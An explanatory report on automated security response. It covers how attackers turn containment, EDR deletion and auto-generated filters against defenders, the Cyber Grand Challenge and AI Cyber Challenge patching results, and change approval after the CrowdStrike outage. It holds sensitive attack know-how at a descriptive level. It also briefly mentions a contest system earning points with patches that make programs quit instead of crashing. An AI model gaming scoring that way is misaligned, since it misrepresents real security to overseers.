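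An attacker can choose which machine is wrongly isolated and when, but the threshold formula treats false positives as random accidents. Suppose that wrongly isolating a retailer's payment server costs $200,000 on an ordinary day and $1 million on the busiest shopping day of the year. If waiting costs $20,000 on either day, the threshold rises from about 91% to 1,000,000 / 1,020,000, or about 98%. An organization that expects sabotage should set *C* to the cost on its worst day.

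### Forged addresses and locked accounts

Data crosses a network in small packets. The sender writes the return address on each packet, as on an envelope, and can write a false one. If a firewall blocks any address that seems to be attacking, an attacker can send it hostile-looking packets with a business partner's address, and the firewall will block the partner.

This trick works only for some traffic. An ordinary web connection begins with an exchange in which each side must answer the other. The answer to a forged packet goes to the partner, so a distant forger never sees it and can't complete the exchange. A firewall that reacts only to completed connections is therefore much harder to fool, but it will miss attacks that need just one packet, as SQL Slammer did. The example runbook also forbids automated blocking of critical partners, which helps if the list of partners is complete.

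Attackers can get an innocent computer blocked without forging anything, by making it misbehave. In the SANS Internet Storm Center podcast *SANS Stormcast Friday, May 8th, 2026* (2026), the speakers recall a feature, which they think Cisco sold, that automatically blocked any computer scanning others on the internal network. Opening a specially written email could make the recipient's computer look like the scanner and get it blocked.

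Account lockouts have the same weakness. Many systems lock an account after about five wrong passwords to stop people from guessing. Anyone who knows a username can then lock out its owner by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts, can lock out a whole organization even if the attacker only wanted to get in.

A slide presentation hosted by the software company erwin (2026) describes a client whose administrator accounts were all locked, apparently after password spraying. The built-in administrator account, which might have offered a way back in, was also disabled, so responders had to restart a domain controller in a special recovery mode to reactivate that account. The slides promote recovery software and give few details, so they are weak evidence of how common such lockouts are.

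An account lock that expires after 15 minutes does much less harm than one that lasts until the help desk intervenes, because the attacker has to keep guessing passwords to maintain it. Blocking the address the guesses come from would leave the owner's account usable, but many people may share that address, and an attacker with many addresses can switch to another.

### Filters that learn to reject normal traffic

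In the early 2000s, worms spread too fast for people to write filters against them, so researchers built systems that wrote the filters automatically. Such a system collects suspicious traffic, looks for a pattern the samples share, and blocks all traffic that contains it.

Chung and Mok (2006) showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* how to turn automatic signature generators against the networks they protect. The attacker sends traffic that resembles a worm but also contains something found in ordinary visitors' traffic. The generator may then write a filter that blocks those visitors. The filter keeps working after the attacker leaves, until somebody notices and removes it.

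Other researchers had suggested testing each new filter on a collection of normal traffic and discarding the filter if it matched any of it. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this fails if the normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice, and they devised two attacks that such a test can't stop. Any collection is incomplete. Last month's traffic, for example, doesn't include requests for a page that the company will publish tomorrow, or requests that customers make only at the end of the tax year.

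Frick's low-regret method uses a similar test, since it automatically blocks addresses that nobody in the organization has used. An attacker who got a future supplier's address onto a shared threat list could have it blocked in advance. The harm would usually be small because nobody depends on the address yet.

### Security software that deletes the wrong files

SafeBreach, a company that tests defenses by simulating attacks, has found several ways to make security software destroy legitimate files. SecurityWeek reports that SafeBreach researcher Or Yair tested 11 products in 2022 and found six of them vulnerable. His method redirected a malicious file's location after the software had detected the file but before it carried out the deletion, so the software deleted legitimate files instead. With Microsoft's products, this method could delete only whole folders.

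In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) changed what the security software found rather than how it deleted files. They cut a malicious file down to 15 characters that still caused Microsoft Defender to delete a file's contents. Websites constantly save text from strangers, for example in visitor logs and registration forms. When Bar and Cohen got these characters into a log or database, Defender deleted it.

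The attack worked on five widely used database programs, on Windows computers with Defender and on Linux computers with Kaspersky software. Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which use machine learning to recognize malware, were not vulnerable to it. These results suggest that a 15-character match is a poor reason to delete an entire database. Attackers can also manipulate some machine learning systems, for example by writing text that misleads language models.

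Microsoft fixed part of the problem in April 2023, including the remote deletion of databases, and rated the rest a moderate risk that it might fix later. Kaspersky planned improvements but released no patch at the time. A year later, SafeBreach reported that attacks were still possible despite the patches. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* reports that Microsoft partly accepted the findings but decided not to pursue them further.

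Accounts differ on how much access the attacker needs. Bar and Cohen stress that their attacks required no login. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss*, which covers the later research, states that criminals must first have access to the files or databases. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a public registration form could provide enough access if it saves text where the security software will scan it.

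Recovery is harder than it was after Webroot's mistaken quarantines. According to Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024), the researchers found no way to reverse the deletions from within the security tools. An organization would need its own backup.

At the 2023 conference where Bar and Cohen spoke, Bar and another colleague, Omer Attias, showed that attackers could make older versions of Defender misidentify harmless files and delete critical system files. SC Media's *‘Defender Pretender’ turns Windows’ malware protections against itself* reports that this could leave a computer inoperable. In 2010, McAfee accidentally disabled customers' computers in much the same way.

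Text stored in a database doesn't run by itself, so leaving it there for an hour might cost $100, while losing the database might cost $500,000. Under the threshold formula, the software should delete the database without asking only if it is more than 99.98% certain that its detection is correct. No detector has a record that good for a file that strangers can write to, so the software should alert somebody and leave the database alone.

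### An experiment with attack disruption

Marcio Enriquez, who works in security at a Fortune 500 company, ran the most relevant test for containment as a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The idea came from a real incident in the spring of 2025, when an employee typed their credentials into a fake website. Within minutes, Microsoft's attack disruption disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted the account's sign-ins on computers across the organization.

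Defender had correctly detected the attack, but Enriquez says in the podcast that nobody on the team knew the feature was on. Analysts saw the employee's account appear on machine after machine and thought an intruder was spreading through the network. They escalated the case to directors and vice presidents before anyone realized that the activity was Defender's containment. One vice president then asked, "could this be used against us?"

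*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a technique of the same name, in which an attacker deliberately produces strong signs of an intrusion so that automated containment disables the organization's own access. To test it, Enriquez built a small company network using a trial license for Microsoft's E5 plan, with a working Windows domain linked to Microsoft's cloud and 18 made-up users. Scripts made some users sign in and browse the web regularly and others hardly at all, which gave Microsoft Defender a background of ordinary behavior. The attacks came from a separate network.

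Enriquez assumed that the attacker already controlled one machine and had found some usernames, perhaps from public sources. He imitated an intruder working by hand through several accounts, without trying to take over the network, until the signs were strong enough for Defender to act.

Defender disabled all 18 accounts. According to the paper, they included the local domain administrator account, and the domain became inaccessible. Enriquez says in the podcast that he lost the administrator account only after turning on password writeback, a feature that copies password changes from Microsoft's cloud to the organization's own directory. An organization without password writeback might have kept its local administrator account.

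He got back in through a separate account in Microsoft's cloud and used it to reverse the actions. He praises Defender's logs for showing everything it had done, but says there was no easy way to undo it. A company without a working cloud account might have had to recover through a domain controller, like the client in erwin's slides.

The 99% precision that Microsoft reports for its detectors offers little reassurance about attackers who set off alarms on purpose, because the figure comes from real customers, and most real intruders try not to set off alarms. An incident like the one in the lab might even count as correct, because an attacker was present, although disabling every account helped the attacker more than the defender.

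Still, this was one lab with 18 accounts. Disabling every account in a company of 10,000 would require far more activity, and somebody would probably notice before the attacker finished. Enriquez doesn't say in the podcast whether the attacker needed the users' passwords as well as their names. If passwords were needed, the technique is much less alarming, since an intruder with 18 working passwords can do a lot of damage without it.

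The experiment tested disabling accounts, not the newer automatic isolation of computers, although CSO Online discusses the experiment in an article about isolation. A Microsoft spokesperson told CSO Online that the company had no comment on the paper. Microsoft advises customers to leave attack disruption on and exempt particular users, devices or addresses where necessary, because opting out "materially increases risk". It also says customers can reverse automated actions at any time, but they can do so only if they still have an account with permission to reverse them.

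Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, thinks the feature is most important for organizations with too few security staff. But he told CSO Online that it needs careful tuning, because attackers could use an unconfigured version to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. Understaffed organizations are probably also the least likely to configure it.

### How much the attacker gains

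An attacker with full control of a Windows domain can disable accounts without Defender's help, but one who controls a single office computer normally can't. If usernames really are enough, Enriquez's technique would let that second attacker lock people out almost as an administrator could, though it wouldn't let them read anyone's email or encrypt a server.

Turning automated containment against its owner also reveals that an attacker is present, and the attacker may lose whatever accounts they hold. Microsoft describes highly privileged accounts as arguably the most important assets an attacker can have, so a thief would rarely want to waste them. The technique better suits a saboteur or someone who wants to embarrass the company.

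Ransomware groups might want the delay that Ullrich describes. In an attack that Microsoft (2026) investigated, Defender blocked some of the intruder's accounts and thousands of attempts to reach other systems. On the fifth day, the intruder used other privileged accounts to turn off Defender's protections through Group Policy, the Windows system for sending settings to many computers, and then tried to distribute ransomware the same way. Locking out the real administrators first would have made it harder for them to respond, but anyone who can send settings to every computer has simpler ways to do that. Enriquez's technique gives the most new power to attackers with little access, who often can't yet exploit the delay.

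Enriquez describes no real attack of this kind in the podcast. In the 2025 incident, the phishing attack was genuine, the response was correct, and the staff's confusion caused the disruption. An attacker who only wants to annoy an organization can lock accounts by entering wrong passwords, which takes much less skill than triggering automated containment.

### Defenses against provoked containment

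Requiring a second signal protects much better against accidents than against sabotage. The earlier jump from 9% to 99% relied on two independent detectors, but an attacker who sets off one can try to set off the other. Attack disruption already combines several signals, and it still disabled every account in Enriquez's lab. A second signal helps more if the attacker can't easily produce it, such as a phone call in which the employee confirms what they were doing.

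Emergency accounts that automation may not touch protect against the worst outcome, a lockout. Enriquez recommends them, and his own cloud account served as one. An organization with both a local directory and a cloud directory should keep an emergency account in each, because a lockout may spread from one to the other. Enriquez notes that attack disruption works even if Defender's list of exempt users is empty, so an administrator may never learn that the list exists.

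An exempt account is also attractive to an intruder, since Defender won't disable it. Most alerts are false because legitimate activity far outnumbers attacks, but legitimate sign-ins to an emergency account are rare, which makes any sign-in easy to judge. If staff use the account only for two planned drills a year, almost any other sign-in means either an emergency or an attack, and the defender can usually find out which with a phone call.

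A cap on automated containment gives defenders time to respond. In Enriquez's lab, a cap of five accounts an hour would have left 13 of the 18 working for the first hour. If nobody had responded, the last account would have been contained about three hours after the first. The attacker could still choose which five were contained first, and would presumably start with the administrators' accounts.

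An intruder could also exploit a cap by provoking containment of five unimportant accounts to use it up, then working freely through a sixth. The software therefore needs to call a person when it reaches the cap. It also needs a rule that it may never disable the last two working administrator accounts by itself. Enriquez's "system-level constraints" would presumably include rules like this.

Starting with an extra identity check, as Papadaki and colleagues proposed, helps even if nobody realizes that an attacker triggered the response deliberately. If the software asked for a physical security key, the real administrator would lose a minute, while an intruder with only a stolen password would stay out. Microsoft's partial restrictions on domain controllers have a similar advantage, because an attacker gains less by triggering them.

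If disabling a privileged account requires human approval, Enriquez thinks an analyst who saw the domain administrator's account behaving maliciously would make sure they had another way into the network before disabling it. That seems likely, at least when the request shows which accounts Defender has already disabled. An analyst who sees each request separately could easily approve all 18, since the evidence of an intruder would look convincing every time.

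While containment waits for human approval, a real intruder in an administrator's account can keep working. In the public-sector intrusion of June 2025, Microsoft concluded that once the attacker had copied the directory's passwords, it was no longer feasible to stop them from reaching the whole domain. An attacker who knows that approval is required can lengthen the wait by striking at night or by provoking dozens of requests about other accounts, so that the important one sits in the queue.

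Requiring approval only for the last few administrators avoids most of this cost. The earlier threshold for disabling one of several administrators was about 2%, based on $2,000 for a mistake and $100,000 for waiting. Mistakenly disabling the last account that can undo the software's actions might cost $500,000, which would raise the threshold to 500,000 / 600,000, or about 83%. The software should therefore disable the first suspicious administrator account at once but ask a person before disabling the last. An intruder who controls that last account can still use it until somebody answers, so the request should go to a phone rather than a chat channel.

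## What happened when machines defended systems with nobody approving?

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computer systems spent about ten hours attacking one another's software and repairing their own. The rules barred anyone from helping them, because DARPA wanted to see whether machines could find and fix software flaws alone. DARPA published every system's score in every round, so we can work out how many points each system lost through its patching policy. We can also estimate how a system that did nothing would have fared, which a SOC can almost never do for its own network.

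The final had 96 rounds of at least five minutes each and used 82 network services, usually about 15 at a time. The services were small programs that the organizers had written with deliberate flaws. Each system ran its own copy of every service and could patch that copy, filter the traffic reaching it, and attack the other six systems' copies.

### The price of a patch

In each round, a service earned 100 points multiplied by three numbers:

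| Factor | Range | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | Whether the service still worked, and how much time and memory it used |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival attacked the service successfully that round, otherwise 1 |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | How many of the six rivals the system attacked successfully through the same service |

A service that a system left alone therefore earned 200 points in a round when no rival's attack succeeded, and 100 when one did.

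When a machine patched a program, the program's availability score fell to zero for one round, and rivals could download the patched version and look for weaknesses. *House Rules*, a description of the scoring by Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), explains that the penalty imitated real networks, where downtime is expensive. After that round, the machine kept losing points if the patch broke the program or made it use over 5% more time or memory.

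Even a perfect patch thus lost 200 points on a service that nobody attacked. On a service already under attack, it lost only 100 points and earned them back in the next round. The best plan would have been to patch as soon as an attack began. But *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the team's account of building one of the seven systems, describes detecting a successful attack as very difficult.

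The availability score also kept teams from cheating with a program that does nothing, which would be perfectly secure. In the qualifying round, which had different rules, at least one team earned points for defense with patches that made a program quit whenever it was about to crash.

The final provided little evidence about unattended filtering, because all but two teams avoided it. Changing a filter caused a round of downtime, and teams couldn't predict how much a filter would slow their services. The few filters that systems installed were very simple and cut off any connection that seemed to refer to the protected data.

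### Mechanical Phish patches almost everything

Shellphish, a group of hackers based at a university security lab in Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish, a system that made up to three patched versions of each program. Each version used general hardening, which makes many kinds of attack harder without identifying the particular flaw. The system submitted the version with the fastest predicted performance, although that version was also the most likely to be broken.

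Mechanical Phish barely tested these patches. In trials before the final, under 2% of them had broken a program or slowed it too much. The team's own speed measurements differed from DARPA's by about 10%, so the team couldn't use them to check whether a patch stayed within the 5% slowdown allowed. During the final, Mechanical Phish therefore checked only that a patched program didn't crash when it received a few trivial inputs, such as the letter B. If DARPA's feedback later showed poor availability, Mechanical Phish would restore the original program.

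Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 (22%). Ten had broken the service and seven had slowed it too much. The team had tested on programs from earlier stages of the contest, and the ones in the final were harder to patch.

The team had also considered never patching, patching only when attacked, and patching a service only after attacking rivals through it. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team decided a few hours before the start to patch everything. It assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of the services, but they exploited only 20 of the 82 (24%). Nobody could change the policy once the final had begun, so the system applied the same wrong estimate to one service after another.

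Mechanical Phish's automatic rollback caused a separate accident. In round 39, the system patched one service, and for the next two rounds the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. Mechanical Phish responded by withdrawing every patch. In rounds 40 to 42, it scored 3,808 points, while a system that did nothing would have scored 8,700. The difference of about 4,900 points is nearly two-thirds of the gap between Mechanical Phish and second place.

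A person would probably have suspected a shared cause when unrelated services all slowed down at once, but the software evaluated each service separately and reached the same result each time. A limit on how many patches it could withdraw in one round would have contained the damage, much as a containment cap does.

Price and colleagues describe another team, which they don't name, whose system had the opposite fault. It generally patched a service only after signs of an attack, but then kept the patch even when the service stopped working entirely. At the last minute, the team had removed the code for handling poor availability.

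One team's attacks also put rivals' machines into endless loops that used up processing power and could slow their other services. Price and colleagues didn't measure the effect, but such an attack could in principle cause a system like Mechanical Phish to remove good patches.

### Mayhem and Xandra

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the final and $2 million. Xandra, built by the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second. The table shows the official scores and Team Shellphish's count of successful attacks, in which an attack that succeeded against one service for three rounds counts as three. It also includes an estimate of what each system gained or lost by defending itself, taken from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a presentation from the Xandra team.

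| System | Final score | Successful attacks suffered | Effect of its defenses on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 160 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 61 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 68 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 87 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 104 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 189 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 127 | −24,690 |

Five of the seven systems would have scored higher if they had left their own services alone.

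Mayhem won despite ranking sixth in security, because it ranked first in availability. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, describes how Mayhem, his company's system, decided whether to deploy a patch. The system automatically wrote tests that recorded how the original program behaved, then ran them on each patched version to check that it still worked and hadn't slowed down. If a patch added about 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the original, flawed program unless it detected a likely attack.

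This is close to the threshold formula, since the system compared the harm done by a patch with the chance that the patch was needed. Mayhem patched only ten programs, by Team Shellphish's count. Davidson's figures show that it lost 477 points on services that nobody exploited, about as many as two or three unnecessary patches would lose. It probably would have patched more if it hadn't failed partway through.

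Xandra seems to have patched most services in advance, as Mechanical Phish did, but with patches that rarely caused trouble. In Davidson's figures, it lost 13,441 points on the 62 services that nobody exploited, close to the 12,400 it would have lost by installing one perfect patch on each. This conflicts with Team Shellphish's guess that Xandra patched only when it detected an attack.

Dividing Davidson's totals by the number of services gives a threshold for each system's patches:

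| Per service | Xandra | Mechanical Phish |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost if nobody exploited it | 217 | 408 |
| Points gained if somebody did | 754 | 658 |
| Chance of attack at which patching breaks even | 22% | 38% |

Rivals exploited 24% of the services, so patching in advance was barely worthwhile for Xandra and clearly a mistake for Mechanical Phish. The Mechanical Phish team overestimated the danger, and this did so much harm partly because its patches were unreliable.

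### The system that did nothing

The analyst fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's data to calculate what a system would have scored if it had neither patched nor attacked. For each service in each round, the imaginary system received 100 points if any rival's attack had worked against anyone, and 200 otherwise. Its total of 258,500 would have placed third and won $750,000.

The analysis relies on the organizers' scores for each round, which fuzyll couldn't fully audit. It may also miss attacks that would have worked against an opponent that never patched, but failed because every real opponent had.

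In its own calculation, Team Shellphish assumed that an attack that had worked against anyone would keep working against an unpatched system until the service left the contest. This lowered the do-nothing score to 255,678, still third but only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. The team doubted that many more attacks had gone uncounted, because Mayhem had patched so few programs that most attacks would have had at least one victim.

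DARPA's equipment also introduced measurement error, sometimes recording slightly less than full availability for untouched services. Mechanical Phish averaged only 98.2% in the first round of each service, before it could have patched anything. If fuzyll's imaginary system had averaged the same throughout, it would have lost about 4,500 points and finished just behind Mechanical Phish. The safer conclusion is that doing nothing would have roughly tied for third place.

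Team Shellphish also calculated how Mechanical Phish would have done with other patching policies:

| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch a service only after attacking through it | 271,506 | First |

Patching therefore lowered the system's score by 12,613 points, close to Davidson's separate estimate of 12,146. The winning policy uses Mechanical Phish's ability to exploit a flaw as a warning that rivals probably can too. The team chose among these policies with hindsight, though, and any rival could have improved its own score in the same way.

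Mayhem's failure during the final was a partial real-life test of doing nothing. Accounts differ on when it failed. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports a crash "more than halfway into the tournament", while fuzyll writes that Mayhem was idle for the last 30 or so rounds. Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49.

In fuzyll's table, Mayhem's score stays close to the do-nothing score from round 38 onward, usually within a few points, and matches it exactly from round 71 to 94. The accounts are consistent if Mayhem stopped gaining anything around round 38, made its last one or two successful attacks by round 49, and shut down completely later. The scores can't show exactly when it failed, because a working system whose attacks and patches achieve nothing scores about the same as an idle one.

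Over the last 58 rounds, Mayhem scored 385 fewer points than the imaginary system. Xandra was still working but gained only 823 points on Mayhem, so Mayhem kept most of its earlier lead.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. This time the systems could use language models, and they worked on real open-source software such as the network tool Wireshark. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

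DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported that the systems found 54 of the organizers' 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA later raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The new percentages match a total of 63 planted flaws, the number that *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts after leaving out projects the organizers didn't score.

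DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be proving a flaw, patching it, judging a warning about it or linking these results. The seven systems spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single system would have cost less per flaw, since several often worked on the same one. Even $8,300 might be cheap for fixing a serious flaw in widely used software.

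No live service went offline in this contest, so a bad patch did much less harm to a score than in 2016. If half of a team's submissions on a challenge were wrong, it lost only 6% of its points for that challenge. The results therefore show how well the systems wrote patches, but not whether they could judge when to install one.

Their accuracy varied widely. Zhang and colleagues report that 84% of patches from Team Atlanta, the winner, were correct, compared with 32% from the security company Theori. Penalties dropped Theori from second place to third. Shellphish competed again, this time with all its patches correct. Its new system tested each patched program for five minutes with automatically generated inputs, but Zhang and colleagues think it may also have patched easier flaws.

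Automated tests can miss a bad patch. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, and two people independently reviewed the patches that passed every automated check. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One patch for an image library, for example, stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

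Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The review took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per patch, roughly as long as the contest systems took to write one. The results strongly support human review of patches, because the reviewers found errors that the software's own tests had missed. But the reviewers had far more time than an analyst who has ten minutes to approve an isolation.

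Reliability mattered as much as skill. The systems in second and third place stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases. Team Atlanta won with almost 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Mayhem had earned points while idle, but an idle system earned nothing in this contest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

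The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H, the US health-research agency that helped run the contest, counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. The contest company Kudu Dynamics and two partner organizations coordinated the reports to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. Those maintainers decide whether to use a patch, so the patches still needed human approval. Neither ARPA-H nor Zhang and colleagues say how many the maintainers accepted.

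### Training agents in simulation

Researchers can test containment as well as patching on simulated networks. In CAGE Challenge 2, a 2022 contest organized by defense researchers from five countries, software agents defended a small simulated company network against an intruder. An agent could remove the intruder by restoring a machine to a clean state, but it lost one point for doing so because this disrupted the machine's users. It lost a tenth of a point for each turn the intruder had full control of an office computer, and one point per turn for an important server.

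Under this scoring, restoring an office computer was worthwhile only if it would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten turns, or if the intruder might use it to reach something more valuable. The defender lost ten points for each turn the company's main operational server was disrupted, so an agent that ignored office computers could lose heavily later. An agent trained on these scores learns to disrupt people's work when the contest designers' penalties make it worthwhile, and those penalties may not suit a hospital or a bank.

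Simulations also don't settle what an agent should be forbidden to do. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents that use language models. It found that researchers had built agents that can act, but had not yet set clear limits on the agents' authority or made their behavior auditable.

### From contest scores to real networks

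The result of the 2016 final depended heavily on how many points a service lost when it was successfully attacked. It lost 100 points for the round, half as many as it would have lost by being taken offline. If the loss had been about 181 points and the systems had behaved the same way, Xandra would have caught up with Mayhem, because it suffered 99 fewer successful attacks. With a loss of about 121 points, Mechanical Phish would have caught up with fuzyll's imaginary system.

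An organization can't infer from the do-nothing score that it should leave its own systems unpatched, because on a real network a break-in is often much worse than a few minutes offline. The services in the final were separate programs with no stored files, so an intruder couldn't use one to reach another or steal years of records. Patching was also safer in the final than on a real network, since a bad patch couldn't corrupt anyone's data and the original program was always available.

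Speed would also matter more outside the contest. Davidson reports that the systems found and patched copies of famous flaws, including the one that SQL Slammer used, in under five minutes. That is very fast for a patch, but a worm like Slammer would already have spread widely by then. The patch therefore has to be in place before the attack starts.

The attackers in the final were also fairly weak. Mayhem later finished last of 15 against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. Better attackers would have exploited more of the 82 services, making it more useful to patch in advance. If they had exploited 70%, as Team Shellphish expected, patching everything would have been worthwhile even with Mechanical Phish's unreliable patches, for which the break-even rate was only 38%.

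## Should patches install themselves or wait for change approval?

A bad patch in the Cyber Grand Challenge lowered a system's score by a few hundred points, but in a company it can stop payroll or a production line. Most large organizations therefore review changes to their systems before making them, a process called change approval. The review takes time, and attackers can use the flaw until somebody installs the patch.

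### From change request to maintenance window

Suppose a software company releases a patch for a retailer's payment server. Under ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, the patch would typically go through these steps:

1. An engineer files a change request that describes the patch, the server, the risks and a rollback plan.
2. The engineer installs the patch on a test copy of the server and checks that payments still work.
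3. A change advisory board, made up of managers and specialists from the affected departments, approves the request, rejects it or asks for more tests.
4. The team installs the patch during a maintenance window, a period such as early Sunday morning when an interruption does little harm.
5. If payments fail afterwards, the team follows the rollback plan, for example by restoring a copy of the server saved just before the change.

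ITIL also has two faster routes.

| Route | Typical use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A patch for the payment server | The board, at its next meeting |
| Emergency | A patch for a flaw that attackers are already using | A few managers by phone, who complete the paperwork later |
| Standard | Monthly updates for office laptops | Nobody at the time, because the organization approved the procedure in advance |

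A standard change is approved in advance, so software can carry it out without asking anyone. Customers usually treat new antivirus rules as standard changes or exempt them from change approval.

The normal route is slow even when everybody agrees. If the board meets once a week, a request waits three and a half days on average before anyone discusses it. If the server has one maintenance window a month, the approved patch waits another two weeks or so.

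### What DORA found about outside approval

The best-known evidence on whether these boards prevent failures comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analyzes four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses. Respondents reported how often their teams released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, what share of changes failed, and how their organizations approved changes.

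| Approval arrangement | Association with delivery performance |
|---|---|
| Somebody outside the team approves every change | Lower |
| Somebody outside the team approves only high-risk changes | None found |
| Colleagues review each other's changes | Higher |
| Nobody approves changes | Higher |

Part of this result is close to true by definition, because the performance score rewards speed and waiting for a board takes time. The more useful finding is that outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed, so the delay did not appear to make changes safer. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It also found that organizations with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

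Respondents to these surveys estimated their own failure rates. DORA recruited many of them through professional networks, so they may not be typical. Organizations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board, which could hide a real benefit. The surveys mostly concern software that a team writes itself, and they did not measure break-ins.

Still, a plausible reason for the result is that a colleague who reviews a change can read the code, while a board member usually reads a description of it. Customers can't read the code of a Microsoft patch, so they can't peer-review it. They can learn much more by running the patch on a few real computers than by reading a description of it.

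### How many flaws, and how fast attackers use them

Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

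At the average rate, attackers would exploit about 20 of those 1,400 flaws. A board that spent five minutes on each flaw would need almost 117 hours to review them all. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so a customer can't install only the fixes for those 20.

Attackers have become much faster at using the flaws they choose. Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. CrowdStrike's more recent figure for the fastest attackers is 35 minutes. Organizations seem to be getting worse at keeping up. Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws, cites a 2026 Verizon report in which organizations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they fixed 38%.

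A version of the threshold formula shows when to hurry. Let *r* be the chance that attackers break in through the flaw during the extra wait, and *L* the loss if they do. Let *q* be the chance that the patch has a fault that the wait would reveal, and *B* the damage from that fault. Installing the patch at once is cheaper when:

*r* × *L* > *q* × *B*

Suppose a break-in at the payment server costs $5 million, a faulty patch costs $200,000, and one patch in 100 has a fault that two weeks of testing would find. Testing saves $2,000 per patch on average, so the retailer should skip the test if the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is above 0.04%.

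An average flaw has a 1.4% chance of ever being exploited. If attackers who exploit it then have a one in 100 chance of hitting this server within two weeks, waiting costs about $700, and the retailer should test the patch first. Once attackers are known to be using the flaw, waiting costs $50,000, and the retailer should install the patch immediately. These figures are invented, but the two costs are so far apart that better estimates would probably not change either answer.

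### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's EDR software, Falcon, consists of a program on each computer and content files that define what the program looks for. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the program carefully and released them in stages, but it sent content files to all customers at once, often several times a day, so that Falcon could recognize new attacks quickly.

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of Channel File 291, a content file meant to detect attackers misusing named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, the error was that the rules in the file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20.

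Earlier versions of the file had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never tried to read it. The new version required a particular value, so the program looked for the missing item, read memory it should not have, and crashed. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. It also starts early, so most computers crashed again whenever they restarted.

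CrowdStrike's automatic check for content files was written as if the program supplied 21 items. The company relied on that check and on tests of earlier files, and did not run the new file on a real computer before releasing it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, or roughly 109,000 a minute. These were less than 1% of Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on many of them. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

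CrowdStrike's corrected file did little for computers that crashed before they could receive it, as had happened with McAfee's faulty rule in 2010. Technicians had to start many of them in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find and type in a 48-digit key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of affected computers were working again by 25 July.

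Many customers thought they had protected themselves against this by setting Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the newest release, so that others would discover any faults first. But the setting applied only to the program itself. A hospital that kept all its computers two versions behind still received Channel File 291 at the same time as everyone else.

A change advisory board would probably have approved the file if asked, since it looked like a routine detection update. Installing it on ten computers first would have revealed the fault within minutes.

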